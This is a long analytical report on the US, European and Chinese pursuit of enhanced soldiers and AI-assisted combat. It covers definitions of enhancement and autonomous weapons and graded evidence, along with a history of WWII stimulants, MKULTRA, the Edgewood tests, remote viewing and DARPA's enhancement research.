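# The race for "super soldiers" and AI-enhanced combat among the United States, Europe and China

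## What a super soldier is, and how claims about one can be graded

In popular usage, a super soldier is a soldier whose strength, senses, alertness or endurance far exceed the normal human range because of drugs, genes, implants or machines. The term is not technical, but scholars of military law and ethics also use it, as in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *The Ethical and Legal Significance of Super Soldiers* (2024). Armies gave soldiers amphetamines in the Second World War. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, has funded work on human enhancement since the 1970s. Since about 2017, most of the competition among the United States, China and Europe has moved to artificial intelligence, including software that finds targets, drones that steer themselves and weapons that can choose what to attack.

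Human enhancement and combat software belong in the same report because people have to operate the machines, and people are slow. The Arms Control Association's *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* calls augmentation the "binding agent" between humans and machines. A soldier cannot direct a swarm of drones with a radio and two hands, but perhaps could with a better display or, one day, a link to the brain.

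### Optimisation and enhancement

*Augmentation Nation*, a 2025 policy brief by Davis, Dajee and Bhayana from Harvard's Belfer Center, uses two definitions from earlier multinational and German military studies. Performance optimisation brings a person up to the limit of their biological potential through training, sleep and diet. Human enhancement takes a person past that limit or adds an ability that humans lack.

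The brief sorts enhancement into four kinds. Physical enhancement adds strength or endurance, for example through a powered exoskeleton, a motorised frame worn over the limbs that carries part of the load. Sensory enhancement includes augmented-reality displays, which lay maps and markers over what the wearer sees. Cognitive enhancement improves alertness or thinking, and the brief's example is modafinil, a prescription drug that keeps people awake. Biological enhancement changes the body from within, for instance through gene therapy that improves a physical trait.

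The scheme is useful, but its categories overlap. The first three are defined by what improves and the last by how, so modafinil could fit two of them. The Arms Control Association article makes a simpler distinction between external enhancements, such as exoskeletons and wearable sensors, and internal ones, such as drugs. This distinction is useful because a soldier can take off an external enhancement but not an internal one.

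Davis and colleagues also rate how close each technology is to use. They divide the Technology Readiness Level, a nine-step engineering scale, into three bands: basic research (levels 1 to 3), field prototypes (4 to 6) and deployable systems (7 to 9). Their table covers 21 technologies, from exoskeletons, prosthetic limbs and retinal implants to AI decision support, brain-to-brain communication and heritable gene edits. Level 9 means a proven product on the market, which can be a civilian market. Cochlear implants, for example, are mature because surgeons fit them routinely, but that does not make them useful to an infantryman. The table has no endnotes, so a reader cannot trace a rating back to a test.

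The brief is also a piece of advocacy. It calls on Washington to treat human augmentation as a defence domain on a par with cyber or space and to "surge" investment in it, warning that "delay is decline". It also calls for shared ethical limits with allies, including a ban on experiments without consent. The case for spending gets stronger the closer China appears to be, so the brief's sources matter. Its sentence on Chinese institutes "reportedly" pursuing gene editing and brain interfaces for troops rests on a 2019 US Army blog post. It cites a Taipei newspaper editorial for the perception that China is free of Western ethical scruples, and a 2022 White House document for a figure on DARPA's 2024 budget. The claims may still be true, and the brief's definitions don't depend on these sources, but they are thin support for an urgent conclusion. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law already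 worries that cycles of hype waste money in this field.

### AI-enhanced combat

AI enters combat in three roles, and the difference between them is mostly a matter of who decides.

A decision support system gathers and ranks information, such as possible targets, for a human who decides. Ukraine's Delta, for example, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. It now combines feeds from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors with reports that civilians send through chatbots, so that a unit can see what is in front of it and whose drone is where. The American Maven Smart System does related work, with an emphasis on intelligence and targeting.

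An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

Another category is machines that work with a soldier. The person still decides the aim of the mission, while the machine takes over some of the flying, looking or carrying. According to CSIS, a strike by one first-person-view drone in Ukraine typically needs three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the decision. AI already does some of this work, such as recognising targets and helping with navigation.

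### The dispute over autonomous weapons

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, notes that there is no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The American definition is in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It depends on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. A weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets on its own once someone has switched it on. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

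Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander might exercise hours before a strike, when choosing where and when to release the weapon. People often get the directive wrong, including people who work under it. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official told reporters that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in each decision to strike. Horowitz (2025), a former Pentagon official, correctly calls that requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

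The phrase "specific target groups" is a harder problem. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends on who selects the target, and that the directive leaves the size and nature of a group unclear. If an operator marks one column of tanks and sends a munition after it, the operator has selected the target. But if the order is to hit any tank in a certain valley, a lawyer could call those tanks a group too, and the weapon would still be semi-autonomous on paper even though it chose which tanks to hit.

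Diplomats at the United Nations have also argued over how to define an autonomous weapon, in a group of governmental experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular arms. In 2025 the chair's draft covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target. By December, the experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) had "identify, select, and engage". The added verb matters because a weapon must then perform all three functions to count. If a separate sensor or a human analyst identifies the target, a state could argue that its weapon falls outside the definition. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, lists "identify" among the most debated issues of the week. The worry that the word would narrow the definition persisted in early 2026, according to the disarmament group's *CCW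 Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

The chair tried to close some of these gaps in September 2026, hours before the group was due to adopt its report. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session, the chair said the working definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A "specific group of targets" is one that the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the machine chooses from that class, the weapon counts as autonomous. On that reading, the column of tanks is a specific group of targets and the valley is not.

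It is a sensible answer, but it has little force. Turkey stated for the record that the text is descriptive, creates no new legal duties and does not require constant direct human control. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called the draft definition workable and urged states not to narrow it. In November, the treaty's review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

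CSIS wants a wider definition for a different reason. If software fuses the sensor feeds, assigns the targets and decides when to strike, the lethal decision is made in that software, and a rule that covers only the drone misses it. The paper would count any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further intervention, whether it sits in a munition or runs on a server. That follows the directive's own logic. But the paper also extends the rule to any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader and could include a program that only ranks intelligence reports. The paper also shows how hard it is to use "autonomous" consistently. It says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and later that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine.

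The definitions above come from the 2023 version of the American directive, which may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. CSIS gives the deadline as 90 days, which ran out in early September.

### Hard cases

Whether a drug counts as optimisation or enhancement depends on the dose and the purpose. Coffee that gives a tired sentry back some of the alertness of a good night's sleep is optimisation. Enough caffeine to keep a crew working through a second night is closer to enhancement, because it pushes them past what an unaided body would do. The same is true of modafinil. It requires a prescription, but that requirement does not mark a biological limit.

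Night-vision goggles meet the definition of an enhancement because they give their wearer an ability that no human eye has, but soldiers think of them as kit and hand them back. Davis and colleagues report that many legal commentators also treat sensory and cognitive aids as personal equipment, because a separate weapon does the harm. An exoskeleton that amplifies force, or a brain interface that controls a weapon, could more plausibly count as a means of warfare. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of any new means of warfare before they adopt it.

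The labels are less helpful for a drone pilot aided by AI. The Belfer table lists AI decision support as cognitive augmentation, so every officer with targeting software would count as an enhanced human. That can be defended, as it can for the goggles, but it obscures the more important question of whether the pilot or the drone picks the target. While the software steadies the flight and highlights a vehicle, the drone is a machine working with a soldier. It becomes an autonomous weapon once the pilot releases it to choose among vehicles, which can happen within the same minute.

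Whether a brain-computer interface counts as treatment or enhancement depends on its use. These devices link a person with a machine by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it; some are implants and others work from outside the skull. Most people would call it treatment when a device restores a lost ability, such as by giving a paralysed patient control of a prosthetic arm, but a device that lets a healthy soldier steer a drone by thought adds a new ability. The Belfer brief blurs this distinction by defining sensory augmentation as technology that "expands or restores" perception, so its table includes cochlear implants. Unlike goggles, implants also create a problem when a soldier leaves the army. Davis and colleagues ask whether the device still belongs to the government and whether anyone could order its removal.

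### The competitors

In the United States, the main actors are the Pentagon, DARPA, the armed services and a growing number of technology companies. In China, they are the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the laboratories associated with it. The PLA expects what it calls intelligentized warfare, in which AI and related technologies are decisive, and the state's policy of military-civil fusion draws civilian research and companies into military work.

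Europe is harder to define because the European Union has no army. Its institutions write rules and pay for research, including through a defence fund that supports augmented-reality helmets and biomedical projects, but the soldiers belong to member states such as France and Germany. In this report, "Europe" means the EU institutions, the member states and Britain, which has left the EU but is still allied with France and Germany through NATO. The comparison excludes Russia and Ukraine, though much of the evidence on how drones and software perform in battle comes from their war.

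An arms race occurs when rivals build up their forces in response to each other. If two countries buy the same drone because each has watched the fighting in Ukraine, they are responding to the war rather than to each other, so they are not in an arms race. Whether the present competition is an arms race therefore depends on motives as well as spending.

### Four grades of evidence

Military programmes attract boasts, denials and made-up stories. Sorting each claim by the evidence for it helps a reader tell them apart.

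| Grade | What stands behind the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | Records that outsiders can inspect, such as papers, contracts, budgets, test reports or declassified files | The Department of Defense has published its definition of an autonomous weapon. |
| Official claim | The word of a government or official who has not published the evidence | An official told NOTUS that a human has always been in the loop when US forces use autonomous functions. |
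| Inference | Analysts' reasoning from indirect evidence, such as doctrine or the work of military laboratories | Davis and colleagues think China could lead the world in biological enhancement by 2030. |
| Rumour | Public repetition, with no source that anyone can trace and check | Davis and colleagues mention a "reported" Russian brain-chip project and cite nothing for it. |

Each claim is graded on its own, regardless of who makes it, so one Harvard brief can contain both an inference and a rumour. Grades can also change. A contract or a laboratory paper would lift the claim about the Russian chip out of the bottom row, while careless retelling can lower a claim's grade. Davis and colleagues imagine Chinese special forces with "gene tweaks for night vision" in a sentence that begins with "if", and a retelling that dropped the "if" would present a hypothetical as fact.

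A documented claim is proven only as far as the document covers it. Directive 3000.09 establishes American policy but does not show how a particular unit used a particular drone. An official claim may well be true, but governments have reasons to exaggerate a capability that might deter an enemy and to deny one that might embarrass them, and an outsider usually cannot tell which reason applies.

Claims about special access programmes are the hardest to grade. These are classified American programmes that restrict who may know about them more tightly than ordinary secrecy rules do. While such a programme is running, outsiders have only official statements, inference, rumour and perhaps a line in a budget. Documents tend to emerge decades later, if at all.

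## 1939 to 1995: what secret enhancement programmes turned out to contain

Enough records of four older programmes are public for outsiders to compare what officials feared with what the work achieved. The four are the use of stimulants in the Second World War, the CIA's search for mind-control drugs, the US Army's chemical tests on volunteers, and an American attempt at psychic spying. Fear of a rival played some part in all of them. Only the stimulants reached ordinary soldiers in large numbers.

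### Stimulants in the Second World War

Germany's wartime stimulant was Pervitin, a brand of methamphetamine that the Berlin company Temmler introduced in 1938. Otto Ranke, a military doctor, tried it on 90 college students and decided that it would help Germany win the war, according to Pruitt on the History website. In April 1940 a "stimulant decree" released more than 35 million tablets of Pervitin and a similar product, Isophan. DW's *Germany, the original drug lab* gives the same number for the invasion of France. That was only about three tablets per serviceman a month, according to Facts and Details' *History of Amphetamines and Methamphetamines*, though tank drivers and pilots presumably took far more than clerks.

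Pervitin held off drowsiness for up to 48 hours and brought temporary euphoria and confidence, according to *Drugs for the Wehrmacht*, from German History in Documents and Images. But Deutschlandmuseum's *Stimulant Pervitin* describes complaints of side effects from civilian buyers, and the writer Norman Ohler reports that the government brought the drug under the Reich Opium Act in 1941. Facts and Details reports that the armed forces stopped mass distribution after April 1941, because of the side effects and several deaths, and supervised later use more closely. It took this from Wikipedia, so the details are weakly sourced, but a cutback in 1941 fits the change in the law. It also fits the site's production figures of about 7.5 million tablets in all of 1941 and 9 million in each of the next two years.

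Britain came to the same idea separately. Pugh (2016) draws on official files to describe how in *The Royal Air Force, Bomber Command and the use of Benzedrine Sulphate*. In August 1939 Robert Saundby, who set the air force's operational requirements, asked its doctors for "a harmless stimulant" that would let crews work for abnormally long periods. He soon advised colleagues to avoid the word "drug" because enemy propagandists might use it. The doctors knew of Benzedrine, a brand of amphetamine, but distrusted its uneven effects, and in September 1939 the RAF forbade its pilots to take it on duty. After France fell, British newspapers described German troops as "drugged" and "doped", and in September 1940 the Chiefs of Staff discussed whether British forces should have stimulants too.

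The RAF spent two years testing Benzedrine before deciding whether to use it. In 1941 Frederick Bartlett, a professor who specialised in fatigue, concluded from the evidence that the drug did not raise performance but kept people awake and interested in their task, so their performance fell less as they tired. He warned against taking it regularly or using it as a substitute for sleep. The RAF doctor Roland Winfield then studied the drug on twenty bomber sorties. He found it most useful on the way home, when crews relaxed too early and, by Bomber Command's account, tiredness contributed to much heavier losses. Winfield thought airmen could safely take it on every operation of a six-month tour, which goes well beyond Bartlett's advice. His trials were single-blind, so he knew who had taken the drug, and his expectations could have influenced his observations.

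Senior officers had doubts as well. In 1942 Wilfrid Freeman, the vice chief of the air staff, objected that issuing Benzedrine to crews without time to rest would "whip the tired horse". The RAF still approved the drug that November, recommending 10 milligrams per mission, under medical supervision and after a trial dose on the ground. The British Army went further, recommending 20 milligrams a day for five days to troops at El Alamein.

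Historians disagree about why British and American commanders adopted amphetamine. Rasmussen (2011), in *Medical science and the military*, argues that the tests never gave solid grounds for using it and came too late to matter, and that commanders adopted it because it raised confidence and aggression. Pugh replies that the RAF was wary of those effects on mood and wanted the drug for wakefulness. Pugh has the better case for Bomber Command, where approval came about two months after Winfield's report, but that does not settle the matter for the other services.

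British officials were right that the Germans were using a stimulant, but if the 1941 date is correct, the Germans had given up mass distribution about a year and a half before the RAF began. The public learned of the German tablets within months, but British use took longer to emerge. The RAF's official medical history and the official history of the bombing campaign omit it, although an official volume on medical research mentioned the drug in 1953. Rasmussen and Pugh published their detailed accounts some seventy years after the events. The drug also did harm outside the forces. Andreas, in *How World War II got Japan and the US hooked on amphetamines*, blames surplus wartime stocks for epidemics of addiction in both countries. Demand for wakefulness continued after the war, and American researchers later looked for safer ways to meet it.

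### Brainwashing and MKULTRA

In the late 1940s and early 1950s, prisoners of communist governments, including the Hungarian cardinal József Mindszenty and American servicemen in Korea, made confessions that seemed out of character. Many American officials suspected that the Soviet Union and China had drugs or techniques for taking over a mind, and "brainwashing" became the popular word for it.

*Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing transcript, is the best single record of what followed. It reprints a chapter from the Church Committee, the Senate's earlier investigation of the intelligence agencies. The US Navy began looking for truth drugs in 1947, after reports that the Soviets had achieved "amazing results" with them. The CIA's Project BLUEBIRD followed in 1950. It aimed to protect American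 personnel from interrogation, to find out whether one person could control another, and to improve memory, the only one of the three aims that would count as human enhancement.

LSD frightened the CIA most. The agency had reports that the Soviet Union had tried to buy the world's supply, and one officer later testified that "we were literally terrified". On 13 April 1953 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, approved MKULTRA, a plan by his subordinate Richard Helms to study chemical and biological means of altering behaviour. MKULTRA was a way to fund many projects. It let the agency's technical division spend six per cent of its research budget without formal contracts, which would have revealed the government's interest.

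Over about ten years, the CIA funded 149 subprojects. Fourteen definitely tested drugs or alcohol on volunteers, another 19 probably did, and six tested them on people without their knowledge. Eight dealt with hypnosis, one with extrasensory perception, and four with stage magic, including ways to slip someone a drug unnoticed. The work involved 80 institutions, including 44 colleges and universities, and most of the institutions and people involved did not know that the CIA was paying.

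Some subjects were prisoners at a centre for drug addicts in Lexington, Kentucky. They volunteered and were rewarded with the drug they were addicted to. Others had no choice. Officers of the Bureau of Narcotics, working for the CIA, picked up strangers in bars, took them to apartments in New York and San Francisco and put LSD in their food or drink. Sometimes an observer watched through a one-way mirror. The officers had no scientific training, no doctor was present, and they could seldom find the subjects again after the first few hours. Ethics aside, these defects made the experiments nearly worthless. The CIA's inspector general pointed out most of the defects in 1963.

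The best-known victim was Frank Olson, a civilian Army scientist. At a meeting of Army and CIA scientists on 19 November 1953, he drank about 70 micrograms of LSD that a CIA officer had put in a bottle of Cointreau. Olson became paranoid and depressed. Nine days later he fell to his death from a tenth-floor hotel window in New York. The CIA helped his family obtain death benefits but did not tell them about the LSD. It went on drugging unsuspecting people for another ten years.

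It is hard to say exactly what the agency gained from the programme. At the 1977 hearing Frank Laubinger, a CIA technical officer, told senators that he knew of no drug from it that had ever reached operational use. But the Church Committee chapter in the same volume reports that by 1957 the CIA had developed six drugs for operations and used them on 33 people, and that by 1963 the number had grown substantially. Laubinger may not have known this. Stansfield Turner, by then the agency's director, said there was no evidence of "great usefulness", and the surviving papers probably do not support a firmer conclusion.

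The original fear was mostly wrong. John Gittinger, a CIA psychologist who had studied Chinese interrogation, testified that by about 1962 he was satisfied that brainwashing depended on isolation, sustained stress and long questioning rather than on drugs or any exotic device. He complained that the film *The Manchurian Candidate* had "made something impossible look plausible". Turner would not rule out that other countries had used mind-altering drugs, but he agreed that MKULTRA had continued after the CIA learned that its rivals lacked the drug it had first feared.

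By then the programme had changed from a defence into an attempt to build the same weapon, but Helms kept citing the Soviet Union to justify it. In November 1964, after the CIA had suspended the secret tests, he warned the director of "apparent Soviet aggressiveness" in the covert use of chemicals and asked to resume them. The director made no decision, and the tests stayed suspended.

Secrecy had also kept the programme from people inside the CIA who might have stopped it. The agency's lawyers did not hear about the later tests on unsuspecting people until the 1970s. An inspection in 1957 missed the tests, and an inspector found them by accident in 1963. His superiors had them stopped within months. The public did not learn of MKULTRA until 1975, 22 years after it began.

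### Edgewood and the Army's LSD tests

The Army ran its own, larger programme at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland. The Department of Defense's *Edgewood Arsenal Chemical Agent Exposure Studies* (2015) counts about 7,000 volunteers between 1955 and 1975. Army doctors exposed them to nerve agents, antidotes, hallucinogens, irritants and blistering agents, though some received only a placebo or tested equipment. The stated purpose was to protect troops from chemical attack. The researchers mostly measured how badly a chemical impaired a soldier and how well a treatment restored him, rather than trying to enhance his normal abilities.

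The Army also tested LSD as a weapon. According to the Senate committee, between 1955 and 1958 it gave the drug to more than 1,000 soldiers to see whether LSD could incapacitate an enemy. It then gave LSD to 95 more to study the drug's value in interrogation. At a mock social reception, experimenters slipped it to volunteers who did not know the test's purpose. In other trials they questioned drugged volunteers with a lie detector or shut them in isolation chambers. All the volunteers had signed a consent form that did not name the drug and mentioned only "transitory discomfort".

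The planners again cited Soviet activity to justify their work. A 1959 study by the US Army Intelligence Center cited a report that the Soviets had bought a quantity of LSD in 1951 "reputed to be sufficient for 50 million doses", which was little better than a rumour in the terms of the previous section. The same study called for trials on real suspects abroad, and in 1961 and 1962 Army teams in Europe and the Far East interrogated at least 16 people after giving them LSD without their knowledge. One was an American soldier who had admitted stealing classified documents. His interrogators threatened to keep him drugged until he went permanently insane. In the Far East, a suspected spy lay semiconscious for about half an hour, and the team was still questioning him more than seventeen hours after the dose.

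The 1959 study reported that there had not been "a single case of residual ill effect" among more than 1,000 volunteers, and that a literature search and talks with other researchers had turned up no lasting damage in normal people. Olson, who had worked for the Army, had died six years earlier, but the CIA had not told Army intelligence about his death. Army officers, in turn, chose not to consult the CIA until they had field results that would strengthen their position. The Senate committee concluded that the CIA's silence may well have led the Army into an unnecessary and potentially lethal programme. This is the clearest case in these files of secrecy itself putting people in danger.

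The Army's inspector general examined the volunteer programme only after Congress began to ask questions in 1975, according to a summary in the Institute of Medicine's *Veterans at Risk* (1993). The American Homefront Project's *Decades After Secret Chemical Tests, Veterans Await Notification and Medical Care* (2018) reports that the Army had sworn the volunteers to secrecy and told them to expect no lasting harm. In 2016, sixty years after some of the men had taken part, a court ordered the Army to give them new information about possible health effects and to treat any illness that it could attribute to the tests.

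It is still uncertain whether the tests caused lasting illness. The Department of Defense relies on studies from 1982 to 1985 that found no significant long-term effects. A newer review for the Army listed 18 substances, out of more than 100, that might have such effects. The National Academies' *Review of Report and Approach to Evaluating Long-Term Health Effects* (2018) found that this review did not adequately support its conclusions, because its reviewers neither explained how they had searched the literature nor critically assessed the studies.

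### The destroyed records

Much of the evidence is gone, so better science would not entirely solve the problem. The National Academies committee thought it unlikely that anyone could now establish what each Edgewood volunteer had received. At least some of that loss may have been deliberate. A blog post, *Army Cold War Chemical Research Report* (2017), quotes testimony by Colonel Lawrence Jackley from the inspector general's 1976 report. He said he had destroyed the individual records of men questioned under drugs so that their words could not be used against them later. A blog is a weak source for such a quotation, which needs checking against the report itself.

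The destruction of the MKULTRA files is much better documented. In January 1973 Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who had run the programme, had his staff destroy them on a spoken order from Helms, then director of the CIA. Both men were about to leave the agency. Helms later testified that they wanted to spare the agency's outside helpers embarrassment. The CIA's own rules required it to store old papers so that "the complete story can be reconstructed in later years". One of Gottlieb's assistants protested because the agency had spent millions of dollars on the research and could hardly rebuild it without the files.

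The files had never been complete. The inspector general wrote in 1963 that the staff kept no records of how they planned and approved the tests. In 1975, Senate investigators had to work mainly from his report, an earlier inspection, payment records for 76 of the subprojects, and the memories of retired officers, many of whom said they remembered little.

Seven boxes of MKULTRA papers survived by accident. In 1970 the budget section had sent them to a records store under its own name rather than the project's, so Gottlieb's staff missed them in 1973, as did the CIA employees who searched on the Senate's behalf in 1975. An employee found them in March 1977 while answering a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the American law that lets anyone ask for government records. Senator Edward Kennedy remarked that one private individual had accomplished what two Senate committees could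 not.

The boxes held mostly vouchers and accounts. From these, investigators learned the names of 185 outside researchers and found further evidence of the apartments where agents had drugged strangers. The records also listed what the CIA had spent on red curtains and Toulouse-Lautrec posters for the bedroom in San Francisco. But they contained little about the results and no names of the people drugged without their knowledge, so the agency could not easily find them or offer them medical care. In the CIA's *Statement of Director of Central Intelligence* (1977), Turner was still reporting to senators that September on efforts to find more documents.

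The gaps in the records may conceal abuses worse than the known ones, and they also leave room for stories that nobody can disprove. A person who believes that MKULTRA produced a programmed assassin can always say that the proof was destroyed in 1973. The surviving evidence points to crude and mostly useless experiments, but it cannot rule out everything else.

### Remote viewing

The CIA's interest in extrasensory perception continued after MKULTRA ended. In the early 1970s, American officials began funding psychic research because of reports that the Soviet Union was doing the same. The programme had several sponsors and code names, and is best known by its last name, Stargate. Its total cost is usually estimated at about $20 million, which is small for a defence programme that lasted more than twenty years.

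Most of the research concerned remote viewing, the supposed ability to describe a distant place or object without any ordinary information about it. Stanford Research Institute in California, later SRI International, did this research from 1973 to 1989. In a typical early test, a team visited a randomly chosen place while the "viewer" stayed in the laboratory and described or sketched whatever came to mind. A judge who did not know the right answer then matched the descriptions to a list of places. A declassified SRI report, *Perceptual Augmentation Techniques, Part Two*, covers tests on experienced viewers, beginners and visitors from the sponsoring agency, as well as attempts to predict the output of a random number generator and to detect secret writing. The title shows that the researchers saw the work as a way to enhance the senses, which it would have been if it had worked.

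Snyder and Snyder (1979) gave an early warning in *Summary and Critical Evaluation of Research in Remote Viewing*. They reviewed all the known American experiments under a government contract, paying particular attention to inaccuracy, inconsistency and misinterpretation in the results, and proposed a better procedure. Research continued for another fifteen years, the last three at Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a defence contractor. In the later tests the target was usually a picture, which the judge ranked against four decoys, so guessing alone would put the right picture first one time in five.

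In 1995 Congress and the CIA asked the American Institutes for Research, an independent research organisation, whether the government should keep paying for the research. Its panel went through about 80 publications, according to its draft report. The two main reviewers were Jessica Utts, a statistician sympathetic to the research, and Ray Hyman, a psychologist and long-standing sceptic.

Utts and Hyman both accepted that the viewers in the better experiments had scored above chance, and neither could point to an obvious flaw that explained it. Utts (1995), in *An Assessment of the Evidence for Psychic Functioning*, concluded that the ability was "well established" by the standards of any other science, citing the very long odds against chance and effects of a similar size at other laboratories. Hyman (1995), in *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*, answered that a result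 can be unlikely to be chance without being psychic. Because the SAIC experiments were recent and the programme's own director had done the judging, Hyman wanted independent laboratories to repeat them before anyone drew a conclusion.

Hyman's caution seems right. A statistical test can rule out luck, but not a small leak of information or a habit of the judge, and such errors are more likely when the same few people run every trial. Utts was entitled to ask what the error was, and nobody has identified one. The result remains unexplained, but that falls well short of establishing that people have psychic abilities.

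The CIA cared less about the dispute than about whether the method could help a spy. The final report, *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (Mumford, Rose and Goslin, 1995), found that viewers' descriptions were too vague and too often wrong, and that none had ever guided an intelligence operation. The government closed the programme. Paul Smith, a former Army viewer with a stake in the answer, objects in *Part 3 of a Commentary on the CIA's Remote Viewing Report* that the evaluators saw too little of the research to judge it fairly. His complaint is reasonable for the laboratory work but less persuasive on practical use, because the programme's staff had every reason to show any real intelligence success to the people deciding its future.

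The panel judged American experiments, so its verdict does not establish what Soviet researchers did or found. But if two decades of American work produced nothing a spy could use, a claim that the Soviets had done better would need much stronger evidence than the reports that prompted the American programme.

Some of the American experiments had appeared in print by 1979, so outsiders knew that the research existed, but the government's role was secret. According to Puthoff, the physicist who founded the work at SRI, the CIA admitted in September 1995 to more than two decades of funding through highly classified special access programmes. The public copy of the Snyders' 1979 critique carries a 2003 release stamp.

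## 1999 to 2012: the Pentagon's enhancement research and what it would be worth in battle

Four years after the US government closed its psychic spying programme, DARPA began a new attempt to improve soldiers, this time through biology. DARPA published its aims and some of its budgets, and universities published results, so outsiders could judge much of the research within a few years instead of waiting decades for the files to be released. In 2008 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, calculated how much a better soldier would help in a battle and found that the small improvements then possible with drugs and training would make little difference.

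### Why DARPA turned to biology

DARPA spent its first three decades mostly on weapons systems. In Defense One's *Engineering Humans for War*, the journalist Annie Jacobsen links its turn to biology to the collapse of the Soviet Union, after which Americans learned that the Soviets had built an extensive biological weapons programme. Once DARPA had hired biologists, it began to consider changing soldiers from the inside. Michael Goldblatt, who led much of the work, told Jacobsen that President Clinton had put "lots of money" into countermeasures against unusual pathogens, which left DARPA with plenty to spend on biology.

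The agency's papers show defence against germs was the larger concern. DARPA's compendium of programmes (2002) places it among the most urgent national problems and describes work on sensors, medical treatments and ways to purify air and water. DARPA's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2004/FY 2005 Biennial Budget Estimates* (2003) list $162 million for biological warfare defence in 2003, out of about $2.7 billion for the whole agency.

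The threat from Soviet germ weapons was real, unlike the threat from mind-control drugs that the CIA had feared in the 1950s. It was a reason to buy sensors and vaccines, but it was not evidence that Moscow was building stronger soldiers. DARPA's managers justified enhancement by citing the limits of American troops rather than anything a rival had done.

Goldblatt, a biologist and venture capitalist, became director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office in 1999. Within weeks he was telling his programme managers that future wars would need soldiers with "no physical, physiological, or cognitive limitation". DARPA wrote in a 2002 report that the human "is becoming the weakest link", according to Government Executive's *Defense research agency seeks to create supersoldiers*.

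Joe Bielitzki, one of the programme managers, explained the reasoning at a DARPA conference in 2002. In *Enhancing Human Performance*, he said the Army expected people aged 18 to 24 to carry 39 to 50 kilograms over rough ground for three to five days, eating on the move and hardly sleeping. He thought removing even one limit could be decisive, and gave the example of night-vision goggles, which had let American troops in Afghanistan fight in near-total darkness against an enemy who could not see. The office's projects addressed the remaining limits one at a time: food, sleep, strength, pain and loss of blood.

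Some of the research was ordinary medicine with a military use. By 2002 researchers had stored dried platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, for about a year with good laboratory results, and had begun animal tests. Other ideas were much further off. The journalist Joel Garreau, who interviewed many DARPA scientists before the agency restricted press access, describes several in *Enhancing the Warriors*. One proposal was to train soldiers to stop their own bleeding by concentrating on the wound, and another was to inject them with tiny magnets that could form a dam inside a damaged blood vessel. A "pain vaccine" was meant to block the lasting pain of an injury for at least 30 days while leaving the initial jolt that makes a person pull away.

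### Five days without food

The work on metabolism began with the problem that muscles run short of glycogen, their store of carbohydrate, after about three hours of continuous exercise, as marathon runners know well. Blood sugar can then fall, and the soldier weakens, cramps and loses concentration. By textbook values, a 75-kilogram soldier with 15% body fat still has about 100,000 kilocalories stored as fat, enough for more than two weeks at 6,000 a day. But muscles burn fat more slowly than carbohydrate, and the body usually switches fully to fat only when starving.

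DARPA's *Defense Sciences Research and Technology* (2004), a call for proposals under the name Metabolic Dominance, gave as an example of its goal "continuous peak physical performance and cognitive function for 3 to 5 days", around the clock and without the need for calories. Researchers could try to trigger fat-burning directly, prepare soldiers for it with a special diet, clear waste products from their muscles or find out what causes fatigue. They could also try to increase the number of mitochondria, the structures in cells that turn fuel into energy, since endurance athletes have more of them. Another approach was to keep soldiers cool, and Garreau mentions gloves and booties that drew off heat during exercise.

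The winning teams had 18 months to show that they could switch the body from burning carbohydrate to burning fat and back on demand. DARPA also required the effects to be reversible without harm. These papers describe only DARPA's goals, and no soldier is known to have worked at peak effort for five days without food.

DARPA was inconsistent about whether this counted as enhancement. Steven Wax, a senior official in the Defense Sciences Office, told Government Executive that the agency saw such work as "maintaining the type of capability that the soldier arrives with", which would be optimisation by this report's definitions. Yet the call for proposals, which lists Wax as the contact, was for technology that would provide "superior physiological qualities". Bielitzki was more frank about wanting to turn an average soldier into an Olympic-level endurance athlete on demand, and joked that DARPA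 would know it had succeeded when the International Olympic Committee banned the method.

### Powered suits and brain implants

After he retired from the Army in 1985, General Paul Gorman wrote a paper for DARPA about a "SuperTroop" exoskeleton that would stop a .50-calibre bullet and adjust itself to each wearer's body, but the computers of the time could not have run it. By 2001 DARPA had started two exoskeleton programmes. The main effort had a budget of $40 million over six years, according to Government Executive. Sensors throughout the suit would detect small movements of the wearer's muscles, and the suit would amplify them.

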